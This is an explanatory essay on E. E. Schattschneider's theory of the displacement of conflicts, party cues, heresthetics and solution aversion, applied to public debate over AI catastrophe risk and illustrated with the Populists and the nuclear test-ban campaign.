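# How Conflicts Displace One Another When a Narrow Policy Issue Reaches a Mass Audience

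## What did Schattschneider mean by the displacement of conflicts?

The displacement of conflicts happens when one political dispute replaces another in determining who sides with whom. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1892–1971) introduced the idea in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, and reworked it in *The Displacement of Conflicts*, a chapter of his book *The Semisovereign People* (1960). If he was right, a side can lose a political fight because the public has turned to a different dispute, even if its arguments have not been defeated.

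*E. E. Schattschneider*, a later handbook chapter on the book, presents it as a defence of political parties against the group theories then popular, which explained policy by the pressure of organised interests. It also credits him with developing the concept of agenda-setting, the contest over which questions politics deals with at all. *The Political Science of E. E. Schattschneider* (Adamany, 1972) reports that he read his drafts aloud to his wife Florence and revised them for rhetorical force. His argument therefore relies on maxims, and he warned his listeners in 1957 that no one can prove a point of view of this kind.

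The idea may apply to the dispute over AI catastrophe concern, the worry that advanced AI could cause mass death or escape human control, whether through misuse or through its own actions. Specialists raised it first. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 International AI Safety Report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* summarises the report's risks as malicious use (including biological and chemical risks), malfunctions up to a possible loss of control, and systemic effects such as those on the labour market. Catastrophe concern covers the worst cases of misuse and malfunction but not effects on the labour market.

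### The line of cleavage

A cleavage is a lasting division, such as party, class, region or nation, that sorts people into opposing political camps. Schattschneider explained its importance with a drawing. A circle stands for everyone in a political system, and two straight lines, AB and CD, cut across it at different angles. Moving the division from AB to CD leaves the same people in the circle but changes who is on each side, how large the sides are, what they are fighting about and who wins. The direction of a conflict is where the line runs, and its scope is how many people take part and which ones.

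A change in the direction of a conflict can change who is in the majority, even if nobody changes their mind. In an invented village of a hundred people, sixty want a dam and forty oppose it. All forty opponents also want to keep the village school open, and twenty of the dam's supporters agree with them. The dam's opponents are outnumbered sixty to forty while the village argues about the dam, but they become part of a majority of sixty when the argument shifts to the school. Sixty villagers still want the dam, but twenty of them now campaign alongside its opponents.

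People therefore have a stake in where the line runs as well as in which side wins. Those who hold power under AB have good reason to preserve it, as do those with no hope of power under it to look for another line. Schattschneider suspected that the visible quarrel between the two sides of AB often hides another, between people who want to keep AB and less conspicuous people who want to start a new fight.

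### Why a stronger conflict pushes out a weaker one

Schattschneider told his audience that any modern society holds billions of potential conflicts, but only a few become significant. He compared the rest to alligator eggs, because he had heard that male alligators eat 999 of every 1,000. Institutions prevent some conflicts from developing. A grievance has no political venue if no public body has the power to act on it, and legislative procedure includes many devices for keeping explosive issues out. Organisation of any sort, which he called "the mobilization of bias", favours some conflicts over others.

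Schattschneider, though, thought the most powerful control on conflict was other conflict. He began his argument with how a conflict affects the people on each side. Anything bigger than a brawl needs two camps, and a camp forms only when people who differ on many other matters set those differences aside. Dividing people into camps therefore also unites the people within each camp, and each camp becomes more united as the conflict develops.

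Schattschneider inferred from this that cleavages are very likely to be incompatible, because one cleavage unites people whom another would set against each other. In the village, the dam's supporters cannot stay united against its opponents while fighting each other all-out over the school. A new cleavage can become dominant only if the old one gives way because people forget it, stop being excited by it, or come to see it as irrelevant. Conflicts compete in the sense that people have to choose among them.

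The American sociologist E. A. Ross, writing a generation earlier, also noticed that conflicts interfere with one another, and he thought this was good for social peace. He wrote that a society with a dozen oppositions running in every direction might be in less danger of violence or break-up than a society with a single split. He made an exception for splits that coincide, since these reinforce each other. Coser (1956) restated the view in *The Functions of Social Conflict*, a year before the address, and explained that people in an open society belong to many groups, put only part of themselves into each, and spread their energies over many quarrels, so no single quarrel divides the whole society. Coser suggested that the more conflicts there are, the less intense each will be. He did not extend this to close-knit groups, or to groups in continued struggle with outsiders, which tend to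 suppress quarrels among their own members.

Schattschneider replied that Ross had assumed, without saying so, that all conflicts are equal. If they were, many conflicts would weaken one another and leave only mild tension. But people feel more strongly about some conflicts than others, and the more intense ones are likely to displace the less intense. The result is a ranking in which a few conflicts dominate and suppress many others.

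The disagreement is partly about cause and effect. Coser treated intensity as a result that falls as the number of conflicts rises, while Schattschneider thought intensity comes first and determines how many conflicts survive. Schattschneider offered no measurements to support his view, only the remark that unequal intensity is the more reasonable assumption. It surely is, but Coser could still be right, because even if conflicts are unequal, there could be enough middling ones to stop any of them from taking over. The two men were also asking different questions. Coser wanted to know what keeps a society from tearing apart, and a society may hold together very well while a dispute that matters to the people involved is displaced.

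Unlike college debaters, political opponents seldom agree beforehand on the question, because the choice of question determines who will be in the majority. "He who determines what politics is about runs the country," Schattschneider said, meaning that to choose the alternatives is to choose the conflict. A single voter may also sincerely want two things and defeat one by pursuing the other, which they want more. Schattschneider compared politics to choosing a wife, which means giving up the alternatives, rather than to shopping in a five-and-ten-cent store, where a customer can buy many things.

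### The flank attack

Advocates usually prepare for a frontal attack, in which the other side argues that their claims are false or their remedies too costly. Schattschneider thought the greater hazard was an attack on the flank, by "bigger, collateral, inconsistent, and irrelevant competitors" for the public's attention and loyalty. He treated attention and loyalty together, but separating them is useful. Crowding out happens when a rival issue takes up time that the public, the press or legislators would have given to the original question. A rival for loyalty changes who sides with whom. When people take sides on a new issue according to an existing cleavage, the process is called absorption.

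Schattschneider compared the effect to a battle in which some troops turn at right angles and join their recent enemies in attacking their former comrades, who have meanwhile joined other parts of the enemy's force. A commander who is slow to notice is left holding a deserted battlefield. Similarly, an advocate who misses the shift can go on winning arguments about a question on which hardly anyone still takes sides.

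Most of the cases in the chapter are American. Southern conservatives used racial antagonism to control poor whites. In the 1890s a revival of sectional feeling divided the western and southern branches of the Populists, a radical farmers' movement, and helped set the alignment that followed the election of 1896. Politicians used the division between town and country to check organised labour, and used McCarthyism, the anti-communist campaign of the early 1950s, to destroy various liberal causes. Schattschneider gives the Populists a few sentences and each of the other cases a clause. The examples illustrate his idea, but he does not try to show that the farmers or the unions would have won without the rival conflict, so the cases cannot count as tests.

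In several of the listed cases, people who were already powerful shifted the line of conflict to break up a challenge. The flank attack is therefore not only a tactic of losers, though the theory can give that impression because losers have the most to gain from a new line. Nobody has to plan the shift, either. Schattschneider wrote about displacement mainly as strategy, but a war that nobody began for that purpose could subordinate a domestic quarrel just as thoroughly.

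Participants may find it hard to tell that one conflict is displacing another. Each camp is a coalition of lesser interests that a dominant interest holds together, so people in it say many different things at once. Schattschneider quoted Morton M. Hunt's account of the presidential election of 1856, in which the Know-Nothings, an anti-immigrant party, detested Irish and German newcomers equally. The Irish still became Democrats, and almost all the Germans became Republicans. The two groups would presumably have stood together if the parties had divided over immigration, but they split because the parties had divided over slavery.

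### What makes a conflict dominant

People make millions of attempts to turn something into an issue, and nearly all fail. Schattschneider related success to the intensity of the conflict, its visibility, its ties to parallel cleavages, and the amount of discontent with the existing line-up.

Intensity is the strength of feeling behind a conflict, and an intense conflict can displace others. Visibility depends on whether people can see a policy and connect it with the government. In the address, Schattschneider observed that druggists, bankers and importers are acutely aware of government because it works through them, while most other people see it from a distance. Both sides of a dispute can manipulate visibility. Opponents of public housing pressed for local referendums on housing projects to make the policy more visible. Governments that want to raise revenue painlessly make taxes less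 visible, and Schattschneider doubted that the state could finance itself if everyone who paid a tax knew it at the time.

A parallel cleavage runs in roughly the same direction as the new conflict. An issue that divides people along nearly the same lines as existing divisions picks up what Schattschneider called hangers-on, who join because the alignment suits some other purpose of theirs. Ross's exception for coinciding lines rests on the same observation. A new issue gains strength most easily by attaching to an old division, but the people it gains this way care more about that division than about the new question, a danger Schattschneider did not spell out.

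Every cleavage leaves millions of people discontented because it subordinates their claims, and anyone who proposes a different cleavage can try to recruit them. The majority formed around the existing cleavage and has reason to fear a new issue that might split it. A defeated cause has to decide whether to keep fighting over the old issue or seek a new coalition, and Schattschneider warned that diehards who keep fighting may become a permanently isolated minority. Some conflicts never surface because neither party could survive them. His example was a conflict between rich and poor, since no American party could openly side with the few against the many and survive.

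### Scope and direction

Scope is not one of these four conditions. Schattschneider discussed it under its own heading in the address, separate from direction, using an example of three men. If Tom and Dick are quarrelling and Harry steps in, the quarrel changes whatever Harry does, because a change in the number of participants always changes the balance of forces. People who expect to win in private therefore have reason to keep the matter private, while those who are losing have reason to appeal to public authority and bring in more people. He called these tendencies the privatization and the socialization of conflict, and noted that different ideas support each one. Talk of localism and free enterprise keeps disputes small, while talk of equality and equal protection of the laws enlarges them.

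Schattschneider described scope and direction as related, but he explained only how direction affects scope. When the dividing line falls between regions, disputes within each region don't develop, so fewer people take part than when the line divides people within every region of the country. The reverse claim, that widening a dispute tends to displace it, is an inference from two of his propositions, that each new participant changes a conflict and that intense conflicts subordinate weaker ones.

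These premises support the conclusion only if newcomers arrive with quarrels they already care about more than the question that drew them in. A dispute among a few hundred specialists is intense for them, but to the millions who hear of it later it is minor next to party or livelihood. As the newcomers come to outnumber the specialists, the stronger quarrels are likely to decide where people stand.

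The premise can fail, however. Newcomers might divide along the original line and make both camps larger. They might nearly all join one camp and help it win, which is what a losing side hopes for when it appeals to the public. Or the issue, though new to them, might frighten or anger them more than anything they were already fighting about. In all of these cases the conflict grows but still divides people along the same line, so evidence that a dispute has reached a mass audience is not enough to show that another conflict has displaced it.

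### Objections and later evidence

In the chapter "Party: The 'Non-Displacement' of Conflict", Alan Ware (1979) argued that party divisions are only indirectly related to divisions among the public. He placed cleavages on two levels. Leaders who seek office divide into parties on one level, and the mass public divides over social and economic matters on the other. Citizens understand a cleavage directly where it affects them locally, but they need leaders to connect it with the national argument before they see it as part of something more general. Party candidates do not always have an incentive to make that connection, and when they lack one, a real division among the public can go unexpressed by the parties. Evidence from one level alone is therefore unreliable, because parties may split over a question that most voters do not care about, and voters may stay worried about something that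 neither party mentions.

The book also contains little about the media, a shortcoming that *E. E. Schattschneider* lists. This is a serious omission for a theory that depends so heavily on visibility.

Schattschneider also gave no way to measure intensity. If a conflict counts as more intense only because it won, the claim that intense conflicts displace weaker ones is true by definition. A fair test needs signs that an observer can check separately, and four fit his argument reasonably well. First, the original issue loses attention. Second, people's sides on it come to follow another cleavage. Third, people put a rival aim first when they have to weigh it against the issue, as one would expect if what they want more defeats what they want less. Fourth, legislators pass laws on the subject that omit the original demand.

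The most direct evidence against Schattschneider concerns the second of these signs, the sides people take. Layman, Carsey and colleagues (2010), in *Activists and Conflict Extension in American Party Politics*, tested the view, which they trace in part to his chapter, that parties divide on one main set of issues at a time and draw together on the old set when they split over a new one. They used surveys of activists at the Democratic and Republican national conventions from 1972 to 2004, and scored the activists' opinions on social welfare, race and cultural questions such as abortion from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In 1972 the two parties' activists were already far apart on welfare and race but much closer on culture. The cultural gap grew quickly until 1988. Displacement should have narrowed the older gaps, but they did not narrow, and after 1988 all three gaps widened.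 Layman and his colleagues call this pattern conflict extension.

The survey questions varied from year to year, and only about a fifth of the delegates whom the researchers emailed in 2004 took part, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain. The trend is more certain, because it also appears on questions whose wording changed little or not at all. It appears among ordinary voters too. In *Our politics is polarized on more issues than ever before*, Carsey and Layman compared people who identified as Democrats and as Republicans on four questions that a national election survey asked consistently from 1972 to 2012. The two groups moved further apart on all four, which covered guaranteed jobs, health insurance, help for African Americans and abortion.

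Layman and colleagues explain the change by how American parties choose candidates. Since the 1970s, activists with strong views have been able to enter the nomination process easily, so a candidate gains by courting several activist groups at once, and activists who are loyal to the party then adopt the other groups' positions. Opinions on abortion and welfare, which once cut across each other, came to align. This counts against Schattschneider's claim that cleavages are very likely to be incompatible, but not against his claim about what happens when they are. His own remarks on parallel cleavages also allow for a division between the parties that takes in one issue after another.

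Scholars also dispute how far the older pattern ever held. Carsey and Layman report the conventional wisdom that displacement described most of American history, and they argue that extension has now replaced it. The political scientist David Mayhew, whose critique Layman and colleagues cite, doubted that displacement described even the earlier period, arguing that the parties had always differed over several agendas at once.

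Research on Western Europe suggests that existing divisions play a similar role there. Green-Pedersen and Little (2023), in *Understanding the Conflict of Conflicts*, studied how newer cultural issues enter party competition, with Ireland as a negative case. They argue that such issues become central when the existing conflict between left and right gives established parties a reason to take them up, either to win votes or find coalition partners. If so, an old division can bring a new issue into politics as well as suppress it. A party split over a new question is therefore weak evidence of displacement on its own. The evidence is much stronger if attention to the question has fallen or the law no longer includes the original demand.

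## Why does a larger audience change what a dispute is about?

A larger audience can change what a dispute is about because people who join late know little about the subject and already have political loyalties. Schattschneider saw that newcomers alter a conflict, but he did not explain how older conflicts determine their views on an issue that is new to them. Later political scientists and psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one can operate at a time.

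Zaller (1992), in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, starts from the premise that people differ greatly in how much attention they pay to politics, and therefore in how much political information reaches them. A specialist on a new technology may have followed the technical arguments for years, while a newcomer might hear about it from one headline and one speech. The newcomer will probably learn who supports a proposal long before learning whether it would work.

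People new to a dispute tend to judge a proposal by what it resembles. A rule that companies need a licence before they sell a new machine may remind one person of safety testing for drugs, and another of the building permits that held up his house extension. Both already have opinions about regulation, so they would argue about how much power government should have, rather than whether the machine is dangerous, which is what the specialists were arguing about.

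### Politicians choose the question

Politicians can encourage such a shift. The American political scientist William H. Riker (1920–1993) coined the term heresthetics for manipulating the structure of issues to gain a political advantage, as Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle recount in *William Harrison Riker* (2001). They contrast it with rhetoric, which tries to persuade people. A politician who uses heresthetics changes the choice people face without changing what they want, so that the same preferences produce a different winner.

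In the late 1950s Riker studied whether real votes show the instability that the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem predicts when a group chooses among more than two options. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C; a second ranks them B, C, A; and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Whichever option is ahead, its opponents can defeat it by proposing the right alternative.

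Riker (1986), in *The art of political manipulation*, describes how Abraham Lincoln outmanoeuvred Stephen Douglas when they competed for a Senate seat in Illinois in 1858. Lincoln asked Douglas whether the settlers of a territory could exclude slavery before it became a state. Answering no would offend voters in Illinois, while answering yes would offend the southern Democrats, whose support Douglas needed to become president. Douglas said yes and kept his seat, but southern Democrats ran their own candidate against him in the 1860 presidential election. Lincoln's question raised a matter on which Douglas's coalition was already divided, so it worked without changing anyone's mind about slavery.

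The most useful issue for a politician is one that unites his own supporters and splits the other side's. An issue that specialists raised because they thought it important may suit him for reasons unrelated to its merits. A cause that draws supporters from both parties is especially vulnerable, because an opponent can break up its coalition just by making the question partisan.

### Party cues

A party cue is a signal from party leaders that tells supporters which position is theirs. Zaller's Receive-Accept-Sample model explains why these signals most affect people without a settled view. People receive political messages from leaders and the media, and those who pay more attention receive more. They accept a message unless they know enough to notice that it clashes with their outlook. When an interviewer asks for their opinion, they sample the accepted ideas that come to mind most easily.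 Many people have accepted very few ideas about an unfamiliar issue, so a few messages from their own party can make up most of what they can sample from.

The evidence that voters follow leaders is fairly strong. Lenz, in *Follow the Leader?*, compared citizens' views before and after campaigns, wars, natural disasters, booms and slumps. Even when a policy issue became very prominent, voters rarely moved to the politician who agreed with them about it. More often they picked a politician first and then adopted that politician's policies. Lenz could tell which came first because he used panel data, which come from interviewing the same people more than once. A single survey can show only that a leader's supporters agree with the leader.

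This finding limits what heresthetics can achieve among ordinary voters. An issue chosen to split a rival's supporters wins few votes if those supporters change their opinion and stay with their party. Such an issue may still split activists and legislators, who know the issue and have commitments of their own. The southern Democrats who deserted Douglas had a larger stake in slavery than most voters have in a new technology policy question.

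An experiment with letters from politicians suggests that leaders can win voters over without arguing their case. According to *The Effect of Politicians’ Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S.*, a summary of the work by the research network EGAP, voters who received a letter that only stated a politician's position became significantly more likely to support a position they had opposed. The researchers found no evidence that a letter with an extensive justification had this effect. They also found little sign that voters punish politicians who disagree with them, but warned that this might not hold for every issue.

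Zaller later thought he had made the public look too pliable. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, he kept the core of his model but said his original book had overstated the importance of the opinions it explained, those people report in surveys after hearing from leaders. It had also understated the force of opinions that leaders cannot easily shape, including some that citizens may be unable to put into words. Hochschild, in *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?*, also accepts that the public usually follows, and reviews prominent cases in which it rebelled. Party cues should therefore be weakest where people already have strong feelings about an issue, even if they know few facts about it. Fear of a dangerous technology or of losing a job could be such a feeling.

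### Dislike of the remedy

People sometimes doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, named this tendency and tested for it in four studies, three on environmental science and one on crime. In the main experiment on climate change, described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then evaluated a proposed remedy. The remedy emphasised a carbon tax or other regulation for some participants, and the free market, for example through innovative green technology, for others.

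Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Since a policy proposal doesn't provide evidence about the temperature in 2100, the 33-point difference suggests that the proposed solution affected whether Republicans believed the forecast. Democrats believed it equally in both versions.

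Liberals showed the same tendency on another subject. In the crime study, participants considered violent home break-ins together with a proposal for either looser or tighter gun laws. Those who favoured gun control played down the frequency of break-ins more when the proposal was for looser laws. Solution aversion is therefore a general habit, not one limited to conservatives or to climate science.

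These experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If researchers divide 120 people evenly between two parties and two versions, only 30 Republicans read each version, and a 33-point gap has a margin of error of about 23 points either way. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, and the researchers asked for larger samples. The experiments also measured belief soon after people read about a remedy, whereas in politics people hear about the same remedies for years.

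Ordinary surveys cannot show whether doubt about a problem reduces support for a policy or opposition to the policy reduces belief in the problem. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change and support for climate policy rose together among Democrats, independents and Republicans, and pointed out that either explanation was possible. Campbell and Kay could separate the two explanations because they randomly assigned the remedy each person saw.

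Disliking a remedy can also make a problem seem less important to people who don't deny that it exists. Campbell and Adrienne Kafka call the resulting division issue salience polarization, salience being how much an issue matters to people when they vote or set priorities. As Outrage Overload reports in *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don’t Talk About*, they argue that repeatedly pairing an issue with one camp's ideology makes the camps disagree about whether the issue deserves attention at all. The newsletter illustrates this, without figures, with childhood obesity, which it says was hard to dismiss until Michelle Obama championed school lunch reforms. People who love a remedy can likewise come to regard the problem as urgent.

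### Do leaders or voters move first?

Political scientists disagree about whether party leaders or voters do more to create a division on a new issue. The standard account is Carmines and Stimson's *Issue Evolution* (1989), which traces how race came to divide the American parties. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, summarises it as a top-down process in which party elites took strategic positions on race after 1964 and voters followed.

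Saunders has argued against that account for 25 years, so he is a participant in the debate he describes. He agrees that race set off the change, but he and Alan Abramowitz argued in a 1998 article that voters drove the realignment at least as much as party elites did. In their view, as the elites drew apart in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, voters could see which party matched the views they already had. Conservatives became Republicans and liberals became Democrats without leaders having to push them.

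The accounts make different predictions about a new issue. If leaders decide what the issue is about and voters follow them, opinion could divide soon after the leaders take sides, and reverse if they switch. If voters sort themselves, their answers will follow older commitments on matters such as regulation, innovation and job losses, regardless of who currently runs the party's policy. A leader who took the side that most of the party's voters dislike would lose some of them.

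Leaders move first in both accounts. Voters cannot sort themselves into parties until the parties differ visibly. The accounts disagree only about whether voters respond by changing their opinions or by changing parties. Researchers can tell these responses apart by interviewing the same people before and after the leaders take sides.

For a new issue, I would expect following to come first.

Few people change party over an issue they rarely think about, and Saunders notes that AI ranks well below inflation, immigration and health care among voters' priorities. Lenz's panel surveys also support the view that voters adopt their party's position rather than switch parties to match their own. Switching becomes more plausible over decades, or if AI comes to matter as much as race did.

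Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025) argue in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization* that American partisans have polarised by whole policy domains rather than issue by issue, and that the two parties have done so at different times. Republicans polarised early and thoroughly on race, while the largest group of Democrats stayed neutral or even conservative until recently. If new issues follow this pattern, how partisans divide over a technology will depend heavily on whether people come to see it as a matter of business regulation, national defence or family life. One party's supporters may also take sides years before the other's.

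### How party loyalty can shrink a majority

A hypothetical electorate of 100 voters shows how following a party can affect a popular cause. Party P has 50 supporters, of whom 35 want caution about a new technology and 15 want speed. Party Q also has 50, of whom 30 want caution and 20 want speed. If voters judge the issue on its merits, caution wins 65 to 35.

Now P's leaders adopt caution and Q's leaders adopt speed. This leaves 15 dissenters in P and 30 in Q. Let f be the share of dissenters who switch to their own party's position. Caution gains 15f voters from P and loses 30f from Q, so its total goes from 65 to 65 − 15f.

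| Share of dissenters who follow their party (f) | P supporters for caution | Q supporters for caution | Total for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| 1/3 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 47 | 6 | 53 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

At f = 0.8, caution still has a majority, with 53 supporters. But if the rules require 60 votes, as the US Senate's do for ending debate on most bills, caution falls short once f passes one third. Q supplied 30 of the original 65 supporters but only 6 of the 53, so Q's politicians now have little reason to bargain over the issue.

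Caution would have lost as many supporters if the parties had swapped sides. P would then have lost 35f voters from the cautious camp and Q would have added 20f, which again leaves 65 − 15f. When two parties of equal size take opposite sides, voters who follow their party move any majority towards half. The loss comes from the parties opposing each other, and a cause can gain from party cues when they don't. If Q's leaders had kept quiet, caution would have risen to 65 + 15f, and if both parties had adopted caution, it would have risen to 65 + 35f.

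The formula assumes that dissenters in both parties are equally likely to follow their party. If only a fifth of P's dissenters do so, but four fifths of Q's do, support for caution gains 3 and loses 24. It falls from 65 to 44 and is no longer a majority.

In sorting, by contrast, dissenters keep their opinions and change parties. If four fifths of them do this, 12 voters leave P for Q and 24 leave Q for P. P grows to 62 supporters, while the number of voters who want caution stays at 65. Yet a single survey would look much the same in both cases. After following, 94% of P's supporters and 12% of Q's want caution. After sorting, the figures are about 95% and 16%. So a wide gap between the parties is not enough to tell whether a cause has lost support or one party has lost voters.

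### Measuring the four signs

Loss of attention is the easiest of the four signs of displacement to count. Researchers can track news articles, speeches and legislative hearings on the original question, and ask voters which issues matter most to them. They need both the amount of coverage the question gets and its share of coverage of the wider topic. If articles about a technology rise from 100 a month to 1,000, and those about its most serious danger rise from 20 to 60, the danger's share has fallen from 20% to 6% while its coverage has tripled. Asking voters how worried they are doesn't measure their priorities, because a person may be very worried about something and never base a vote on it.

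Researchers can test whether the sides in a dispute follow another divide by measuring the gap between parties repeatedly and checking whether party or perceived danger better predicts the policies people want. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, using a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more strongly. Left–right ideology did not shape support for regulation or preferences about its design.

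That result counts against absorption, but not decisively, because ideology is not the same as party loyalty and a combined result for seven countries could hide a division in one of them. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a 2023 German survey and found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment, as well as on whether people thought existing policy adequate. The two studies used different questions and methods, so their disagreement does not show that German opinion changed between 2023 and 2025.

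It is harder to learn from ordinary polls whether concern about safety gives way to a rival aim such as innovation, because respondents can favour both when asked about each separately. Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents saw pairs of invented regulatory proposals and had to choose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether they gave authority to government or companies, and whether their rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

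Putting safety first made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win than putting innovation first, roughly four times the effect of either of the other features. Respondents in all seven countries leaned toward safety, although in China the preference was too small to distinguish from chance. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favored safety less strongly than others did. This could matter if the people who send party cues come from the same group.

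The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so "safety" did not mean preventing a catastrophe. They also didn't mention what people would have to give up for safety. To test a particular competing issue, researchers have to include it in the packages people choose between, for example by asking them to choose between a stricter rule and more jobs. Researchers could then add party labels at random to see how many people change their choice when they learn who supports a proposal.

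To check for the fourth sign, laws that omit the original demand, someone has to write down what advocates wanted before the bargaining began and then look for it in the text that passed. A law's title is a poor guide, because a law may have "safety" in its name and contain no limit on the danger that first worried the specialists, or keep such a limit under an unrelated heading. Most bills fail for ordinary reasons, so a failed bill is weak evidence of displacement. The evidence is stronger if legislators pass other rules on the same technology and leave out the original demand.

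### Absorption, crowding out and bundling

The example of the 100 voters also shows how absorption differs from crowding out. The dissenters who follow P or Q are an example of absorption. The issue may get more attention than ever because the parties now fight about it. Surveys would show a widening party gap, but a count of news articles might show no loss of coverage.

Crowding out can happen without anyone changing sides. All 65 voters might still want caution, but only five might let it decide their vote because the rest are more concerned about prices or a war. A candidate could ignore the cautious majority at little risk. Opinion polls would still show strong support for caution, but the issue would rank lower among voters' priorities and get less time in the legislature. Crowding out may be easier to reverse than absorption, since a frightening event can quickly restore attention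 but may not persuade people to abandon their party's position.

Bundling means joining an issue to a stronger one in a single coalition or law. It can help pass a demand that could not pass alone, and the public may hardly notice that demand. Suppose 53 voters want caution and the rules require 60. If a bill combines caution with protection for workers, and ten of the 47 opponents want that protection enough to accept both, the bill has 63 votes. It can still pass if three of the original 53 vote against it because they dislike the protection for workers. If four do, its sponsors have to rewrite the bill and may give up the caution clause.

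## Has this happened to other issues?

Larger or older fights overtook the Populists in the 1890s, the campaign against nuclear weapons after 1963 and, in the United States, the debate over climate change after 1997, but not the debate over the ozone layer. These disputes ran for decades, which is long enough to look for the four signs of displacement and for other causes that could have produced the same result.

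### The Populists and the election of 1896

The first dispute was between farmers and their lenders and the companies they paid for transport. Crop prices fell for most of the thirty years after the Civil War, so a farmer with a fixed debt had to sell more cotton or wheat each year to pay it. The People's Party, or Populists, wanted the government to coin silver freely alongside gold, which would have raised prices. It also wanted an income tax and public ownership of the railways. The party won more than a million votes in the 1892 presidential election, according to the textbook chapter *The People's Party and the Election of 1896*, while newspapers across the country called its supporters cranks and lunatics.

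Farmers in the West and the South shared a grievance but opposed different parties. Republicans usually governed the western states, so Populists there often worked with Democrats. In the South the Democrats governed, and Populists ran against them, sometimes with the help of Black Republicans. Southern Democrats replied that a divided white vote would put Black voters in charge. In 1896 the Democrats nominated William Jennings Bryan on a free-silver platform, and the Populists nominated him too because they feared splitting the silver vote. For western Populists this meant joining an ally, but many southern Populists saw it as a surrender to the party they had spent years fighting.

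Schattschneider blamed the break between the two branches on a revival of sectional feeling. He said the winners were the Bourbons, the conservative Democrats of the South, who secured their monopoly there, and the right wing of the Republican Party, which became supreme in the North and West.

Presidential results fit the second half of that account. In 1892 the Democrat Grover Cleveland carried seven states outside the former slave states, including New York, Illinois and California. In 1904 his party's candidate, Alton Parker, carried thirteen states, all of them former slave states. In *The Winning of the Midwest*, Jensen traces the same change in six Midwestern states, which were closely balanced in 1888 and basically Republican from 1896 until the New Deal of the 1930s.

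The 1896 vote fits this account less well. Bryan carried most of the South and ten western states, so the two regions that sectional feeling had supposedly split backed the same man. He kept only four of the ten in 1900, and Parker won none in 1904. By then new gold discoveries had increased the money supply and farm prices were rising, which made silver a much less urgent issue. The Populist party did fall apart, but its merger with the Democrats and better farm prices could explain much of that without any revival of sectional hatred.

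David Mayhew goes further, breaking the theory of realigning elections into fifteen claims and attacking each one. In *Party Systems and Realignments*, Campbell re-examined the evidence since 1868 to test two of Mayhew's conclusions, that the elections said to begin a realignment can't be told apart from others and that there was no "system of 1896". Jensen's chronology gives Mayhew some support. The Republican landslide in the Midwest came in 1894, a year after a financial panic and two years before Bryan's nomination. Voters who wanted to punish the party in power for a slump would have produced it without a new issue displacing the old one. Still, Schattschneider's claim about the Populists requires only that a conflict divided farmers who would otherwise have stayed together, not that 1896 was a turning point for the whole country.

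The fall in voting supports his story less than it seems to. Turnout dropped from about 79% of eligible voters in 1896 to about 65% in 1904, and one explanation is that a vote matters little where one party always wins. But southern states were also removing voters by law. Mississippi began in 1890 with a poll tax and a literacy test, and other southern states copied it. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 5,000 in 1900, after it adopted a new constitution. Poll taxes also kept out poor white farmers, many of whom had voted Populist.

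Ballots changed in the same years. Parties had printed their own ballots and handed them to voters, until states began printing official ones that people marked in secret. Several states then banned candidates from appearing under two party names, which made alliances like the one behind Bryan much harder for small parties. Engstrom and Kernell assembled new data on election rules and results, and they link the end of the old party-centred voting to changed ballots and less competitive districts.

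Some of this disfranchisement was a tactic in the same struggle. North Carolina's Democrats, for example, imposed their literacy test in 1900, after an alliance of Populists and Republicans had taken the state from them. Race and election law were therefore not wholly separate from the conflict that Schattschneider described. But displacement is a poor name for what happened to a farmer struck off the rolls, because he lost his vote rather than turning to a more exciting conflict.

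Free silver never became law, and Congress formally put the country on the gold standard in 1900. Two other Populist demands, the income tax and the direct election of senators, became part of the Constitution in 1913, but by then the party was gone and other people took the credit.

### Nuclear testing and the treaty of 1963

The argument over nuclear weapons began with a movement of scientists who campaigned after 1945 for international control of atomic energy. Few people outside the movement followed the details. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how fallout drew in the wider public. An American test series in 1954 spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, was turning up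 in wheat and milk, and scientists such as Linus Pauling were warning of leukaemia and genetic damage.

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) made good use of this. Its best-known advertisement showed Benjamin Spock, author of the country's standard baby-care book, frowning at a small girl above the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried." By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to testing. The conflict had moved from who should control the bomb to whether governments should keep contaminating children's food. SANE still wanted to end the arms race, and speakers said so at its New York rally in May 1960, but the public had become involved over the narrower question.

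SANE also suffered the kind of flank attack Schattschneider had in mind when Senator Thomas Dodd charged in 1960 that communists had infiltrated it. The board barred communists from membership and revoked the charter of its New York branch. Pauling and other directors resigned, and the student wing broke away. Dodd had split SANE by raising a question on which its members disagreed, without needing to defend nuclear testing.

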